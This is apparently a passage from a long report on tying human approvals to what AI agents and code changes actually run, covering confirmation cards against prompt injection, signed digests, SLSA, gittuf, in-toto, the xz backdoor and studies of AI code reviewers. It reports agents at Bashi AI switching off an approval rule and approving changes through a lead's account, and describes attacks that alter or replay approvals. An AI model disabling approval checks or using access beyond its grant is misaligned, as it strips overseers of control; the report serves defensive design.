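
The study tested five AI models on 24 invented scenarios, 13 of which were attacks. Its results cover 293 trials, some of which used a version of the card that did not mark untrusted text.

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Prompts per legitimate task |
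|---|---|---|---|
| none | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| ordinary prompt | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |

The ordinary prompt gave almost no protection, although it interrupted the user at least as often as the card did. However, the user was a program that refused every action carrying the card's warning. The zero therefore means that the software flagged every attack the agents attempted. It doesn't show that people would read the card. Since no legitimate task failed because of a refusal, a rule that blocked flagged actions would have done just as well in this test.

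Irshad and colleagues credit the whole improvement to the card's accuracy, but the card also had a warning that the ordinary prompt lacked, so the comparison can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of the warning. A fairer test would show real people the same card with and without its warning. In Hossain and colleagues' study, some participants still approved unsafe requests when the prompt explained the consequences.

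The design also benefits from the simplicity of payments, which a reviewer can usually judge from the recipient and the amount. Irshad and colleagues suggest extending the card to files and other tools by showing details such as the file's path. But the path is not enough to judge a script, as with `python3 setup.py`. They also describe a similar proposal by Weng that decodes a coding agent's real command before asking for approval. Weng tested it on collections of shell commands without a live agent, and it asked for approval too often.

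### Complete or readable?

A display that includes every detail can bury the important one, while a short display depends on someone's judgment about what is important. A trusted summary of the shop's Terraform plan might look like this:

```
DELETES    database "orders", then creates an empty one
CHANGES    server "checkout" memory, 8 GB -> 16 GB
NOT SHOWN  2 other actions; 2 values unknown until the plan runs
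```

This summary is much easier to read than the full plan, and its first line makes the danger obvious. But its designer chose which actions to hide, and one of them removes a network rule, which could matter more than the extra memory. The last line shows that some actions are hidden, and the display should let the reviewer open them. It should also identify the exact plan it describes, for example with a digest.

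Software that the agent can't influence should apply rules the team has reviewed to decide what to hide. Those rules can still be wrong, but a reviewer who finds a mistake can correct it for every later plan. If the agent summarized each plan instead, it would decide each time what to leave out.

### An accurate display can still fail

A display of the shop's timeout change could meet all four requirements and still not reveal the danger, because the connection limit is not part of the change. Adding the limit to the display would help, but only if someone had already realised that the two settings were related.

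People can also approve a danger that is in plain view, as most of the testers did in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts.

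## How can an approval be tied to exactly what runs?

Even when a reviewer carefully reads an accurate display and approves a good change, something else can run. The author may edit the change after the approval, or an agent may send different values when it acts on the approval. A binding is a technical guarantee that only the content the reviewer approved can run under that approval. Bashi AI had no such guarantee when it merged 22 changes based on approvals of earlier revisions.

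### Digests and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short digest. With SHA-256, a common choice, the digest always has 64 characters. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the digest from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. The same data always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same digest.

Older hash functions such as SHA-1 are weaker. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open specification for protecting software on its way from author to user. Its *Threats & mitigations* warns that someone who can make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same SHA-1 digest could get the harmless one approved and then submit the other. Git has traditionally used SHA-1 to identify everything it stores, although current versions detect the known attacks.

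A digest identifies the content but not the person who approved it. A digital signature identifies the approver. The reviewer signs the digest with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The author's name in a Git commit doesn't prove identity because it is easy to fake, according to the design document for gittuf, a security tool for Git. An attestation is a signed statement about software, for example that two people reviewed the version with a certain digest.

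A valid signature on a matching digest proves fairly little. A digest can show that a record hasn't changed, but not that the record is true or that whoever made it had the authority to do so (Brömme, 2026, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*).

### Building a binding

Suppose the online shop's agent wants to raise the payment timeout on the live system. A program that the agent can't influence first writes down the whole request:

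```
action:   set payment.timeout_seconds to 30
target:   online shop, live system
from:     digest of the current settings
expires:  today, 18:00
number:   48213  (for one use only)
```

The program needs a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing each request. Without one, two programs could order the fields differently, or write 30 as 30.0, and get different digests for the same request. *Approve What, Exactly?* found this weakness in a Microsoft design for approving agents' actions. Three of five sample decimal numbers would have produced a different digest in a checker written in another programming language. Such a mismatch blocks a valid approval, which is annoying but safe. The form also has to mark where each field ends. Otherwise, "1" followed by "23" would look the same as "12" followed by "3", and one signature could cover two requests.

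The rest of the binding is a signature and five checks:

```
h = H(canonical request)
s = Sign(reviewer's private key, h)

run only if   s is a valid signature on h
        and   H(canonical form of what is about to run) = h
        and   digest of the current settings = from
        and   the time is before expires
        and   number has not been used
```

Each field prevents a different misuse of the approval:

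| Field | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| action, with every value | someone changes 30 to 300 after the approval |
| target | someone uses an approval for the test system on the live one |
| from | the change goes into a system that differs from the one the reviewer considered |
| expires | someone finds an old, unused approval and runs it months later |
| number | one approved payment to a courier goes out twice |

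The program must mark the number as used before it runs the action. Otherwise, two copies of the request arriving together could both pass the check.

The "from" field is the hardest to get right because a team has to decide which settings the reviewer's judgment depended on, and it may not know. If the field covers only the payment settings, a colleague could halve the shop's connection limit after the approval and the checks would still pass, but if it covers every setting in the company, any edit cancels the approval.

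### From an approved commit to the main branch

Git already provides part of the link between an approval and what runs. A commit contains the digests of the complete file tree and of its parent commits, so the commit's own digest covers every file and the whole history. Changing any file produces a different commit, so an approval tied to the original digest doesn't cover the changed version.

But authors often push new commits after an approval. The hosting site can then cancel the approval, which SLSA now requires for its highest source level. An early draft of the SLSA threat list recommended this but didn't require it because it would reduce productivity. Repeating approvals does slow work down, but software can reduce the delay by confirming that the diff hasn't changed, as it did for the Bashi AI engineer who found a second approval almost effortless.

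Merging can also make the code that runs differ from what reviewers approved. When the shop merges a branch, Git combines it with whatever is on the main branch at that moment. One approved pull request might raise the timeout while another lowers the connection limit in a different file. Git merges both without reporting a conflict, producing a version that no reviewer has seen.

A reviewer can't approve the merge commit in advance, because its digest depends on details such as the time of the merge. However, Git can work out the resulting files beforehand. *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) describes gittuf, in which an approval names the branch, the revision it starts from, and the digest of the file tree that should result. If another change lands first, the starting revision no longer matches and the reviewer has to approve again.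 This check also stops anyone from using an old approval to return the branch to an earlier state.

This ties an approval closely to what runs, but it works better for projects that change infrequently. At the rate Wang reports for Anthropic's main repository, a new change lands about every three seconds, so an approval of this kind would almost always be out of date. A busy team can have people approve the diff and a merge queue test the combined version, but then the tests are the only check on the combination.

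### Who counts as the second person?

SLSA (2025) added requirements for source code in version 1.2, released in November 2025. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels, each of which includes the ones below it:

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | a version control system, so that every revision has its own identifier |
| 2 | a lasting history, with tamper-resistant records of who changed what and when |
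| 3 | rules that the hosting system enforces without gaps, such as required tests |
| 4 | agreement by two trusted people on every change to a protected branch |

The last requirement, two-party review, divided the project's contributors. Many companies turn it on early, but a project with one maintainer may have nobody else to review changes. According to SLSA, the group made it the top level so that small projects could still reach the other three. The group also suggested that reviewers focus on security and not feel obliged to discuss variable names.

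At level 4, the two people can be the person who submits the change and one reviewer, or two reviewers. Both must be humans whom the organisation has authorised. They must approve the final revision, and their approval counts only for the branch and repository where they gave it. A pull request that an agent opens from its own account therefore needs two human reviewers. If a developer submits the same code from their own account, one colleague's review is enough, even if the developer hasn't read the code.

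An organisation can exempt a "trusted robot", such as a dependency bot, from the rule only if nobody acting alone can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent that follows one developer's instructions seems a poor fit for this exemption, because that developer could use it to get around the second reviewer.

SLSA also requires the hosting system to track whether a rule stayed in force. If someone switches the rule off and merges a change, the record of continuous enforcement starts again from a later revision. The agents at Bashi AI that repeatedly switched off the approval rule could still have merged their changes, but the record would have restarted each time, and customers who checked it could have seen the gaps.

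### Who checks the hosting site?

These records still depend on the site that hosts the code. Yelgundhalli and colleagues point out that users can't verify for themselves that a site such as GitHub has enforced its rules or kept an accurate log. A single privileged user can also change the rules.

With gittuf, everyone who pushes a change adds a signed entry to a shared log, which is copied with the repository. Each entry links to earlier ones, so nobody can remove or reorder them unnoticed. Every developer's copy of gittuf checks new entries against the policy that applied at the time, and a single honest developer can discover a violation. A project can require several owners to sign any change to the policy. In tests on repositories as large as those of Git and Kubernetes, gittuf added less than 4 percent to storage and took under 0.59 seconds to verify each push.

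If the hosting site doesn't run these checks itself, developers may notice a bad push only when they next fetch the code. By then an automatic deployment could have released it. OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* (2025) announced that gittuf had moved beyond the foundation's entry stage for new projects, but using it still takes extra effort. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) favors building it into hosting sites, so that clicking "merge" creates a signed entry. The closest thing so far is an app that records GitHub approvals as attestations.

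### From source code to a running program

A build system usually turns source code into the program that runs, so a digest of the source can't identify that program. The build system has to connect the two by signing a provenance statement that lists the source revision, the build settings and the digest of the finished program. Before anyone uses the program, a checker compares this statement with what the team expects. It should reject a program built from an experimental branch, for instance, or with an unexpected setting. SLSA requires the more secure build systems to keep the signing key away from code that runs during a build, because that code could otherwise sign a false statement.

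*in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) extends this idea to the whole process. The project's owner signs a layout that lists the required steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the digests of the files that went in and came out. The user's software then checks that every step took place and that the output of one became the input of the next. For the shop, this would reveal if someone had replaced a file between testing and packaging. The layout also expires, so an attacker can't keep offering an old release as if it were current.

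Torres-Arias and colleagues estimate that three real uses of in-toto could have addressed between 83 and 100 percent of the past attacks they considered. They were evaluating their own tool, and the estimate assumes that users check the records. CNCF (2025), the foundation that hosts in-toto, has since moved the tool to its highest maturity level and named SolarWinds and Autodesk among the users. But in-toto leaves the quality of each step to the project, according to CNCF's *in-toto security self-assessment*. A signed record from someone who never opened the diff therefore satisfies a layout's review requirement.

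Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a check that happens before a program starts on Borg, the system that runs programs on Google's machines. By default, Borg checks that the build system made the program from code in the official repository, and that the configuration, including values an engineer would otherwise type at deployment, came from there too. If the check fails, the program doesn't start, even if the person deploying it has permission to do so. Another process checks running programs at least once a day for any that no longer meet the rules.

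Google allows engineers to override the check in an emergency, because restoring a broken service can be more urgent than reviewing the repair. They have to give a reason, and the system logs a snapshot of the code and alerts the central security team. This is sensible as long as someone follows up on the alerts. The check also depends on the repository having required a review. Google often can't apply the same controls to each outside change in the third-party code it imports.

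### The release that did not match its repository

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, investigated why remote logins on a test machine were slow. The cause was a backdoor in xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. A maintainer had put it there after spending about two years gaining the project's trust.

The project published each release as an archive of source files. For two versions, the archive contained a build instruction that wasn't in the public repository. The instruction activated harmful code hidden in test files, which were in the repository but looked like meaningless data. Someone who read every commit would not have seen the instruction and would have had little chance of understanding the test files. The maintainer's signature on the archive was genuine.

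Reproducible builds let several people build the same source and confirm that they get an identical program. They are a good defence against a compromised build machine, but they would not by themselves have exposed this backdoor, because everyone who built from the released archive in the same way would have got the same harmful program with the same digest.

Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra instruction, but the difference might not have alarmed anyone, because such archives often included generated files that the repository lacked. A stronger check is to recreate the archive from the repository and require an exact match. To pass this check, the maintainer could have added the instruction to the repository, but then a second reviewer would have had the chance to question it.

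### Applying the plan the reviewer read

An engineer who reviews a Terraform plan and then runs the ordinary apply command gets a new plan, computed from the current state of the system. It may contain actions that were not in the one the reviewer saw. The engineer can avoid this by saving the plan to a file and applying that file:

```
terraform plan -out=shop.plan
terraform apply shop.plan
```

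Terraform then carries out the saved actions without computing a new plan. If another Terraform operation has changed its record of the infrastructure since the plan was saved, Terraform rejects the plan as stale. Suppose a reviewer approves a plan on Tuesday to add memory to the checkout server, and a colleague applies a different change on Wednesday before that plan runs. Terraform will reject Tuesday's plan, and the reviewer will have to check a new one.

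This works like the "from" field, but it covers only Terraform's own record. If an operator changes a server by hand after the plan is saved, the record stays the same and Terraform may not detect the change. Values marked "known after apply" also remain unknown until the plan runs.

A saved plan doesn't include the reviewer's approval either. To tie the approval fully to the plan, the shop could have the reviewer sign the digest of `shop.plan` and let its deployment system apply only a file with that digest. It should also set a short expiry time to limit how long the servers can drift from the plan. The file also needs protection because it can contain passwords that the display hides.

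### Binding an agent's actions

European payment rules already tie the approval of a remote payment to its details. *Approve What, Exactly?* explains that the authorisation code must be linked to the amount and payee. The payer has to see both, and the code becomes invalid if either changes. Someone who obtains a code for paying a courier 120 euros therefore can't use it to pay anyone else.

The paper applies this principle to everything an agent does. Its design places a gateway on a separate machine between the agent and the tools it uses:

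1. The agent asks the gateway to carry out an action, such as sending an email.
2. The gateway puts the action into canonical form, with every recipient, file and other value, and computes a digest.
3. It shows the action on the user's phone. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
4. If the user agrees, a key on the phone signs the digest together with a single-use number.
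5. The gateway marks the approval as used and carries out its own stored copy of the action.

Executing the stored copy prevents the agent from altering the action after approval. If the agent sends different values, the gateway rejects them.

The paper also audited ten runtimes, the software that developers use to run agents and connect them to tools. Some properties could not be measured in every one:

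| What the audit tested | Measured in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the approved action stay the same until it runs? | 8 | yes in 3, partly in 1, no in 4 |
| Does an approval work only once? | 7 | yes in 2, partly in 5 |
| Is there a limit on how many approvals an agent can request in one run? | 7 | no in all 7 |

In some of the failures, the runtime saved the action while it waited and later ran whatever the saved copy contained. If someone had changed a payment from 120 to 1,200 in between, the earlier approval would have covered the new amount. In the five partial results for single use, restoring an earlier state of the run let the same approval work again. None of the runtimes appeared to produce an approval record that an outsider could verify. Developers can close some of these gaps themselves. The audit did not cover Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

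In simulated attacks, changing or reusing an approved action succeeded every time when the approval named only the session. It never succeeded against the full design. The paper calls this result expected, since the design removes the opportunity altogether. A computer-checked proof supports it too, but the parts about what the user approved assume that:

- the user decides from the trusted details and not the agent's explanation,
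- the agent can't register a key of its own first, and
- the page on the phone shows the same action that the phone signs.

The last assumption matters because the phone uses its key to sign a digest without displaying what the digest stands for. In the experiments, the separate phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted prompt on the agent's own machine. However, none of the simulated attackers had taken over that machine's display, which is when a phone should help. No people took part, so the study doesn't show how often a real user would spot a bad action.

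Another result suggests that the payment rule is too narrow for agents. Against a simulated user, 20 percent of attacks succeeded when the prompt showed only the payee and amount, and 6 percent succeeded when it showed everything. Those two fields describe a payment well, but they omit details of other actions, such as an extra recipient on an email.

### What a perfect match leaves open

A binding covers only the data that went into the digest. A signature on the command `python3 setup.py` doesn't cover the script itself, which the agent could rewrite before running it. Adding the script's digest fixes that, but the script may download something the digest doesn't cover. A digest also can't cover data that doesn't exist yet at the time of approval. Cloudflare's November 2025 outage was caused by a file that a program created only after engineers had changed the database permissions.

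A similar problem arises when a configuration file refers to a dependency by a label such as "latest". The label can later point to new software while the file's digest stays the same. SLSA recommends naming each dependency by its digest instead. The shop would then run exactly the component its reviewer approved, but every security update would require a change to the file and probably another review.

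Stolen keys are harder to deal with, because a thief's signature looks the same as the owner's. Torres-Arias and colleagues designed in-toto so that a key for one step can't be used to forge the others, and gittuf can require signatures from several people. These measures limit the damage from a single theft, but they don't help much if one agent can use every key. An agent may also have access without stealing anything, as did the one that approved changes through the Bashi AI technical lead's account. A reviewer's key should therefore stay on a device the agent can't reach.

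SLSA lists rubber-stamping, collusion between reviewers and changes written to fool a reviewer as threats it does not currently address. A binding that covers future actions can even extend the effect of a careless decision. In one simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?*, the user could tick "allow similar" to approve later actions within set limits. For a simulated user who often approved without reading, this option raised the success rate of one attack from 30 to 70 percent.

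The thieves who robbed Bybit had valid signatures on the exact message that ran. The shop's reviewer could sign the 30-second timeout in the same way, and every check would pass.

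## Do AI reviewers help the human reviewer?

A binding can guarantee that the approved change is the one that runs, but it can't make the approval a good one. Many teams now have an AI model read each change and point out problems. They can do this in three ways:

- The AI posts its comments before the human reviewer starts reading.
- The human reads the change and asks the AI for help when they want it.
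- The AI reviews the change instead of a human.

If a person also reviews the change, the AI's comments can affect what that person looks at, so the AI's own detection rate is only part of the result.

### When the AI comments first

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reviews by GPT-4 help human reviewers. Twenty-nine developers wrote 72 reviews of small Python and Java programs in which the researchers had planted 48 issues, from duplicated code to logic errors. For a third of the reviews, the developers worked alone. For another third, they started from GPT-4's review and could keep, edit or delete its comments. For the rest, they started from a list of every planted issue, which the researchers had written but presented as an AI's work.

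| Result | No AI review | GPT-4's review | List of every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| issues of any kind per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| review time (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| reviewer's confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

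On average, developers kept 89 percent of the issues in GPT-4's reviews. Those reviews already contained 42 percent of the planted issues, so developers who started from them added few of their own. They mostly commented in the same places as GPT-4, and the extra issues in their reviews tended to be minor. One serious bug that GPT-4 missed made a program convert numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

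The differences in time were not statistically significant, but there was no sign that AI comments saved time. Even developers with a complete and correct list of issues had to check each one against the code. With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Most of the planted issues were also maintainability problems, so the result is weaker evidence about bugs that cause outages.

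Spadini and colleagues found that an existing comment did not make reviewers miss other types of defect. Their reviewers saw a comment about a particular bug, whereas GPT-4's reviews listed about nine issues each. Perhaps a long list makes the review look finished.

### Would a better model change the result?

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a current model. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* still call for controlled studies of how AI affects reviewers.

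The complete list is the best available guide to what a much better model would do. It led to better final reviews, but only because the developers kept the items on it. The experiment did not test whether people would notice a serious bug missing from an otherwise excellent list, and catching such bugs is the main reason to keep a human reviewer.

The finding about time has more support. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes Meta's randomized trials of a tool that turns reviewers' comments into suggested patches. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see the patches, because they felt responsible for checking them. The delay disappeared when Meta showed the patches to authors and collapsed them for reviewers. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) cites an industrial study in which developers resolved 73.8 percent of automated comments, but pull requests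 took longer to close.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* found a different pattern in public projects. It examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects. In many of these projects, reviews started by an AI agent reached decisions faster but were not better. The study is observational, so the agents may not have caused the difference. Faster decisions are also no benefit if reviewers just stopped looking sooner.

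### Asking for help

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) describes a study at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which ten practitioners each reviewed two of the company's pull requests with an AI assistant. For one pull request, the assistant began with a summary and a list of possible concerns. For the other, it only answered the reviewer's questions. The researchers included the second version partly because Tufano and colleagues had found that AI comments narrow reviewers' attention.

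Overall, participants preferred the AI to go first, especially when a pull request was large or the code was unfamiliar. This makes sense because someone who doesn't know the code may not know what to ask. But the researchers studied participants' experiences and did not measure how many bugs they caught, so the preferred version was not necessarily the safer one.

AI help on request suits a reviewer who already suspects a problem. At the online shop, the reviewer of the 30-second timeout could ask what else has to wait when the payment company is slow. The AI could search the whole code base and find the connection limit, which the diff doesn't show. A reviewer who never thought to ask would still approve the change.

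Newman and colleagues found that developers like AI help but don't fully trust its effect on their own reviewing. In their survey, 78 percent of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4 percent said it had made them worse. Yet 46 percent worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after they relied on AI, and 54 percent said the AI's comments missed important issues at least half the time. Developers had strategies, such as giving the AI team-specific instructions, for most of the severe problems with AI review, but none for overreliance.

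People who used AI for review also found it slightly harder to keep up with the number of pull requests. Overload probably leads people to use AI, so this doesn't show that AI slows them down, but it gives no sign that AI solves the overload.

### How many bugs do AI reviewers find?

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a benchmark from 1,000 GitHub pull requests, each containing a bug that people later identified. A human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge in half of them, and the rest were merged with the bug. The AI reviewer could read the whole repository and run code, and nobody told it there was a bug. It succeeded if one of its top five comments described the bug.

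Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9 percent of the bugs. Each pull request took it about ten minutes and cost about three dollars. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, caught 47.7 percent. Opus 5 found 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2 percent of the bugs they had missed. The missed bugs had already reached the main code base, so finding most of them is a strong argument for AI review.

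However, performance fell by as much as 25.5 percent on 800 further pull requests from two large private code bases, where bugs were less often visible in the diff. AI reviewers also missed more bugs in larger changes, much as people do. In one change to the browser-testing tool Selenium, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both said it worked. The benchmark doesn't count false alarms, so it can't show how many useless comments a person would have to read.

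In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested AI reviewers on patches that look right and pass the usual tests, which is a harder case. Coding agents had written 90 such patches for Django, a web framework. The researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, mainly by using stricter tests. Three Claude models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering.

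| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted (low, medium, high effort) | Correct patches rejected (low, medium, high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 6%, 6%, 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 6%, 9%, 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 6%, 20%, 11% |

Even the best setting let almost half of the wrong patches through. If one patch in six were wrong, review by Opus at high effort would raise the share of correct patches from 83 percent of all patches to 91 percent of those it accepted. That is useful, but it isn't enough to protect a payment system. The true performance may be better, because 32 of the patches counted as wrong failed tests for something the original request may not have required. The study comes from a company whose product uses AI to review every change, so it had little reason to make AI reviewers look bad.

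An AI reviewer can also be too strict. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent rejected all 157 buggy programs but also 26 of 143 correct ones. It ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own version and ran only that, so the runs couldn't show whether the original worked.

Supporters of AI review also point to its consistency and stamina. Shen and colleagues found some evidence of consistency when they repeated 20 of Opus's high-effort reviews and every verdict stayed the same. A model doesn't get tired, but it can still review carelessly. At low effort, Opus appeared to rubber-stamp 18 patches, accepting them without any recorded reasoning, and six of them were wrong.

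### What happens without a human reviewer?

In real projects, pull requests reviewed only by AI are merged less often than those reviewed only by humans, but it isn't clear that the AI reviews are the cause. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) looked at agent-written pull requests that had received comments but no formal decision. Projects merged 45 percent of the 281 with only AI reviewers and 68 percent of the 1,176 with only human reviewers.

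Of the pull requests reviewed only by AI, 98 were closed without being merged. In 60 percent of these, fewer than a third of the comments contained keywords that suggested a significant problem. The researchers conclude that noisy comments contribute to abandonment. But a pull request that no person reviews may be abandoned because nobody wants it, and a keyword search can miss useful comments. In addition, the most common reviewer in the abandoned group was GitHub's security bot, which has a narrower job than a general reviewer.

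Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 16.6 percent of AI reviewers' code suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for human suggestions. The adopted AI suggestions increased the code's length and complexity more than adopted human suggestions did.

AI reviewers seem weakest when there is no clear right answer. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied changes to the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns about these changes. Three AI reviewers, given the same changes and the full repository, raised between 1.3 and 3.9 percent of those concerns. Almost a quarter of human comments were about something missing, compared with 5 percent of AI comments. The AI reviewers commented much more on formatting than the humans did.

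These scores are far lower than those on Yang and colleagues' benchmark, partly because an AI got no credit for raising a different but valid concern. The tasks also differed, since a bug makes software do something it shouldn't, while whether an instruction should exist depends on what the team wants.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports AI review without a person only for narrow changes with minor consequences. That seems right for now, but the jump from 47.7 to 71.9 percent in five months suggests that the range of suitable changes could widen quickly.

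### When the author is also an AI

An AI reviewer may miss a mistake for the same reason that the coding agent made it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family share so much of their training that they are not independent reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 percent of bugs. If their misses are unrelated, only 9 percent of bugs (0.3 × 0.3) will get past both. If they always miss the same bugs, 30 percent will still get past both.

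Using a different company's model may not fully prevent shared errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports that Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models overlapped even more.

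Song then tested reviews of 30 code modules, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer. The planted errors also didn't come from Claude's own misunderstandings, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether an author and a reviewer share mistakes.

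*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested code review on mistakes that models had made themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competition problems. A reviewer then read each program without running it and returned it either unchanged or corrected. The table shows the share of programs that passed hidden tests.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
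|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 corrected many of its own mistakes, so having a model review its own work can be useful. It also broke working programs that Claude had written. The reviewer's skill therefore seems to matter at least as much as its independence. The reviewer would probably do less damage in normal code review, where it comments on a change and someone else decides whether to edit it.

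Models may also prefer their own code, though this seems to be mostly because of its style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over one by DeepSeek 75 percent of the time, while two other models chose Haiku's about 64 percent of the time. Haiku's extra preference for its own code disappeared when the researchers removed differences in surface style.

The Selenium mistake had a different cause. Models from more than one company all relied on the author's account. A team could reduce this risk by having the AI review the code against the original request before giving it the author's description.

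### Should people read the change first?

Tufano and colleagues recommend that people finish their own review before they see the AI's comments. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the experiment gives a rough idea of the possible benefit. Developers working alone found 50 percent of the planted issues, and GPT-4 found 42 percent. If their misses were unrelated, the two reviews together would find 71 percent:

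```
1 - (0.50 × 0.58) = 0.71
```

Developers who started from GPT-4's comments found only 50 percent of the issues. The benefit of reading first would probably be smaller than this calculation suggests, because some issues are hard for both people and AI to find.

Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the best AI reviewer would together catch 82.1 percent of the bugs in their benchmark. That total is the half that human reviewers had caught plus the 64.2 percent of the other half that the AI caught. The estimate assumes that people would still find every bug they had found before, which may not be true if the AI's comments draw their attention elsewhere.

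A review tool could enforce the order by hiding the AI's comments until the reviewer submits their own. This would not save the reviewer time, and someone who knows that an AI will check the change may read it less carefully. Hiding the comments also goes against what most of the WirelessCar participants wanted. The tool could still answer the reviewer's questions about unfamiliar code while hiding its list of suspected bugs.

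Teams can also run the AI review before the author requests a human review. Newman and colleagues' respondents rated an early check by the author or an AI tool as the most helpful strategy, and WirelessCar participants also liked the idea. The author can fix the obvious problems first, and the reviewer doesn't start with a list of AI findings that directs their attention. But the reviewer will then see fewer bugs, and people tend to miss a larger share of problems when those problems are rare.

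## Which changes need a person, and is the review working?

A team can increase the share of problematic changes in a reviewer's queue by sending fewer harmless ones there. The team then has to decide, before anyone reads a change, whether it needs human review.

Organisations that sort changes usually consider how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, which part of the system it affects, how risky similar changes have proved, and how much the automated checks would catch. In the online shop, a new button colour is low risk on all of these criteria. Moving the order database is high risk because nobody could recover lost orders. The longer payment timeout is harder to classify. Anyone can reverse it in a minute, but it affects payments, and no test simulates a stalled response from the payment company.

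It is safer to send a change to a person if any one answer is serious. Averaging the answers would be a mistake, because a small, well-tested change that destroys data could be rated as moderate risk.

### How Meta decides

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which reviews up to 25,000 changes a day and merges many of them without a person. Over the previous year, changes per developer had risen by 51 percent and the average change had roughly doubled in size, while the share that people reviewed within 24 hours had fallen.

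The requirements depend on what wrote the change:

| Author | What RADAR requires |
|---|---|
| a program that applies a fixed rule | people approve the rule once, and nobody reviews the individual edits |
| a program that uses a language model to write edits | each change passes fixed checks, a risk score and an AI review |
| an AI agent following a stored prompt | the same, plus 60 days without an incident from that prompt, few reverts or rejections, and a daily limit |
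| a person | a suitable job and an on-call team, fixed checks, a very low risk score and an AI review |

If a person's change passes, they can merge it at once and have a colleague read it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to read it. Reviewing after the merge is reasonable when a team can undo the change, but it would be useless for the order database.

RADAR never merges some kinds of change by itself, including changes to open-source code and to code covered by US financial reporting rules. Before RADAR merges any other change, the AI reviewer must place every edit in a safe category, such as removing unused code, and its confidence must be at least eight out of ten.

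The risk score comes from a model that predicts whether a change will cause an incident. By default, a change written by a person qualifies only if it is among the safest 5 percent, compared with the safest 20 percent for most AI sources and 50 percent for stored prompts with a good record. The looser threshold for stored prompts makes sense because each one does one narrow job repeatedly, so its record is a better guide to its next change than a developer's record is.

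Meta also excludes stored prompts with "test" in their names, to keep agents from changing the test infrastructure without human involvement. Weakening a test can let later faults through, although adding one is usually harmless.

### Can software predict which changes are dangerous?

Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk model that flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but the model would miss 40 percent of the harmful changes.

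Other models predict review effort rather than harm. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, ranked agents' pull requests by how many reviews and comments they were likely to draw. The top 20 percent of the ranking included 69 percent of the pull requests that drew the most. The size of a change and the types of file it touched were much better predictors than its description. The model was less accurate on repositories it had not been trained on.

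In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) predicted fairly reliably whether a project would merge a pull request, but not how much effort the review would take. They recommend using such predictions only as advice.

The shop's timeout change would probably draw no comments and merge quickly, so both models could rank it as easy. A model trained on past merges also counts every bad change that reviewers approved as a success.

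### What does each method miss?

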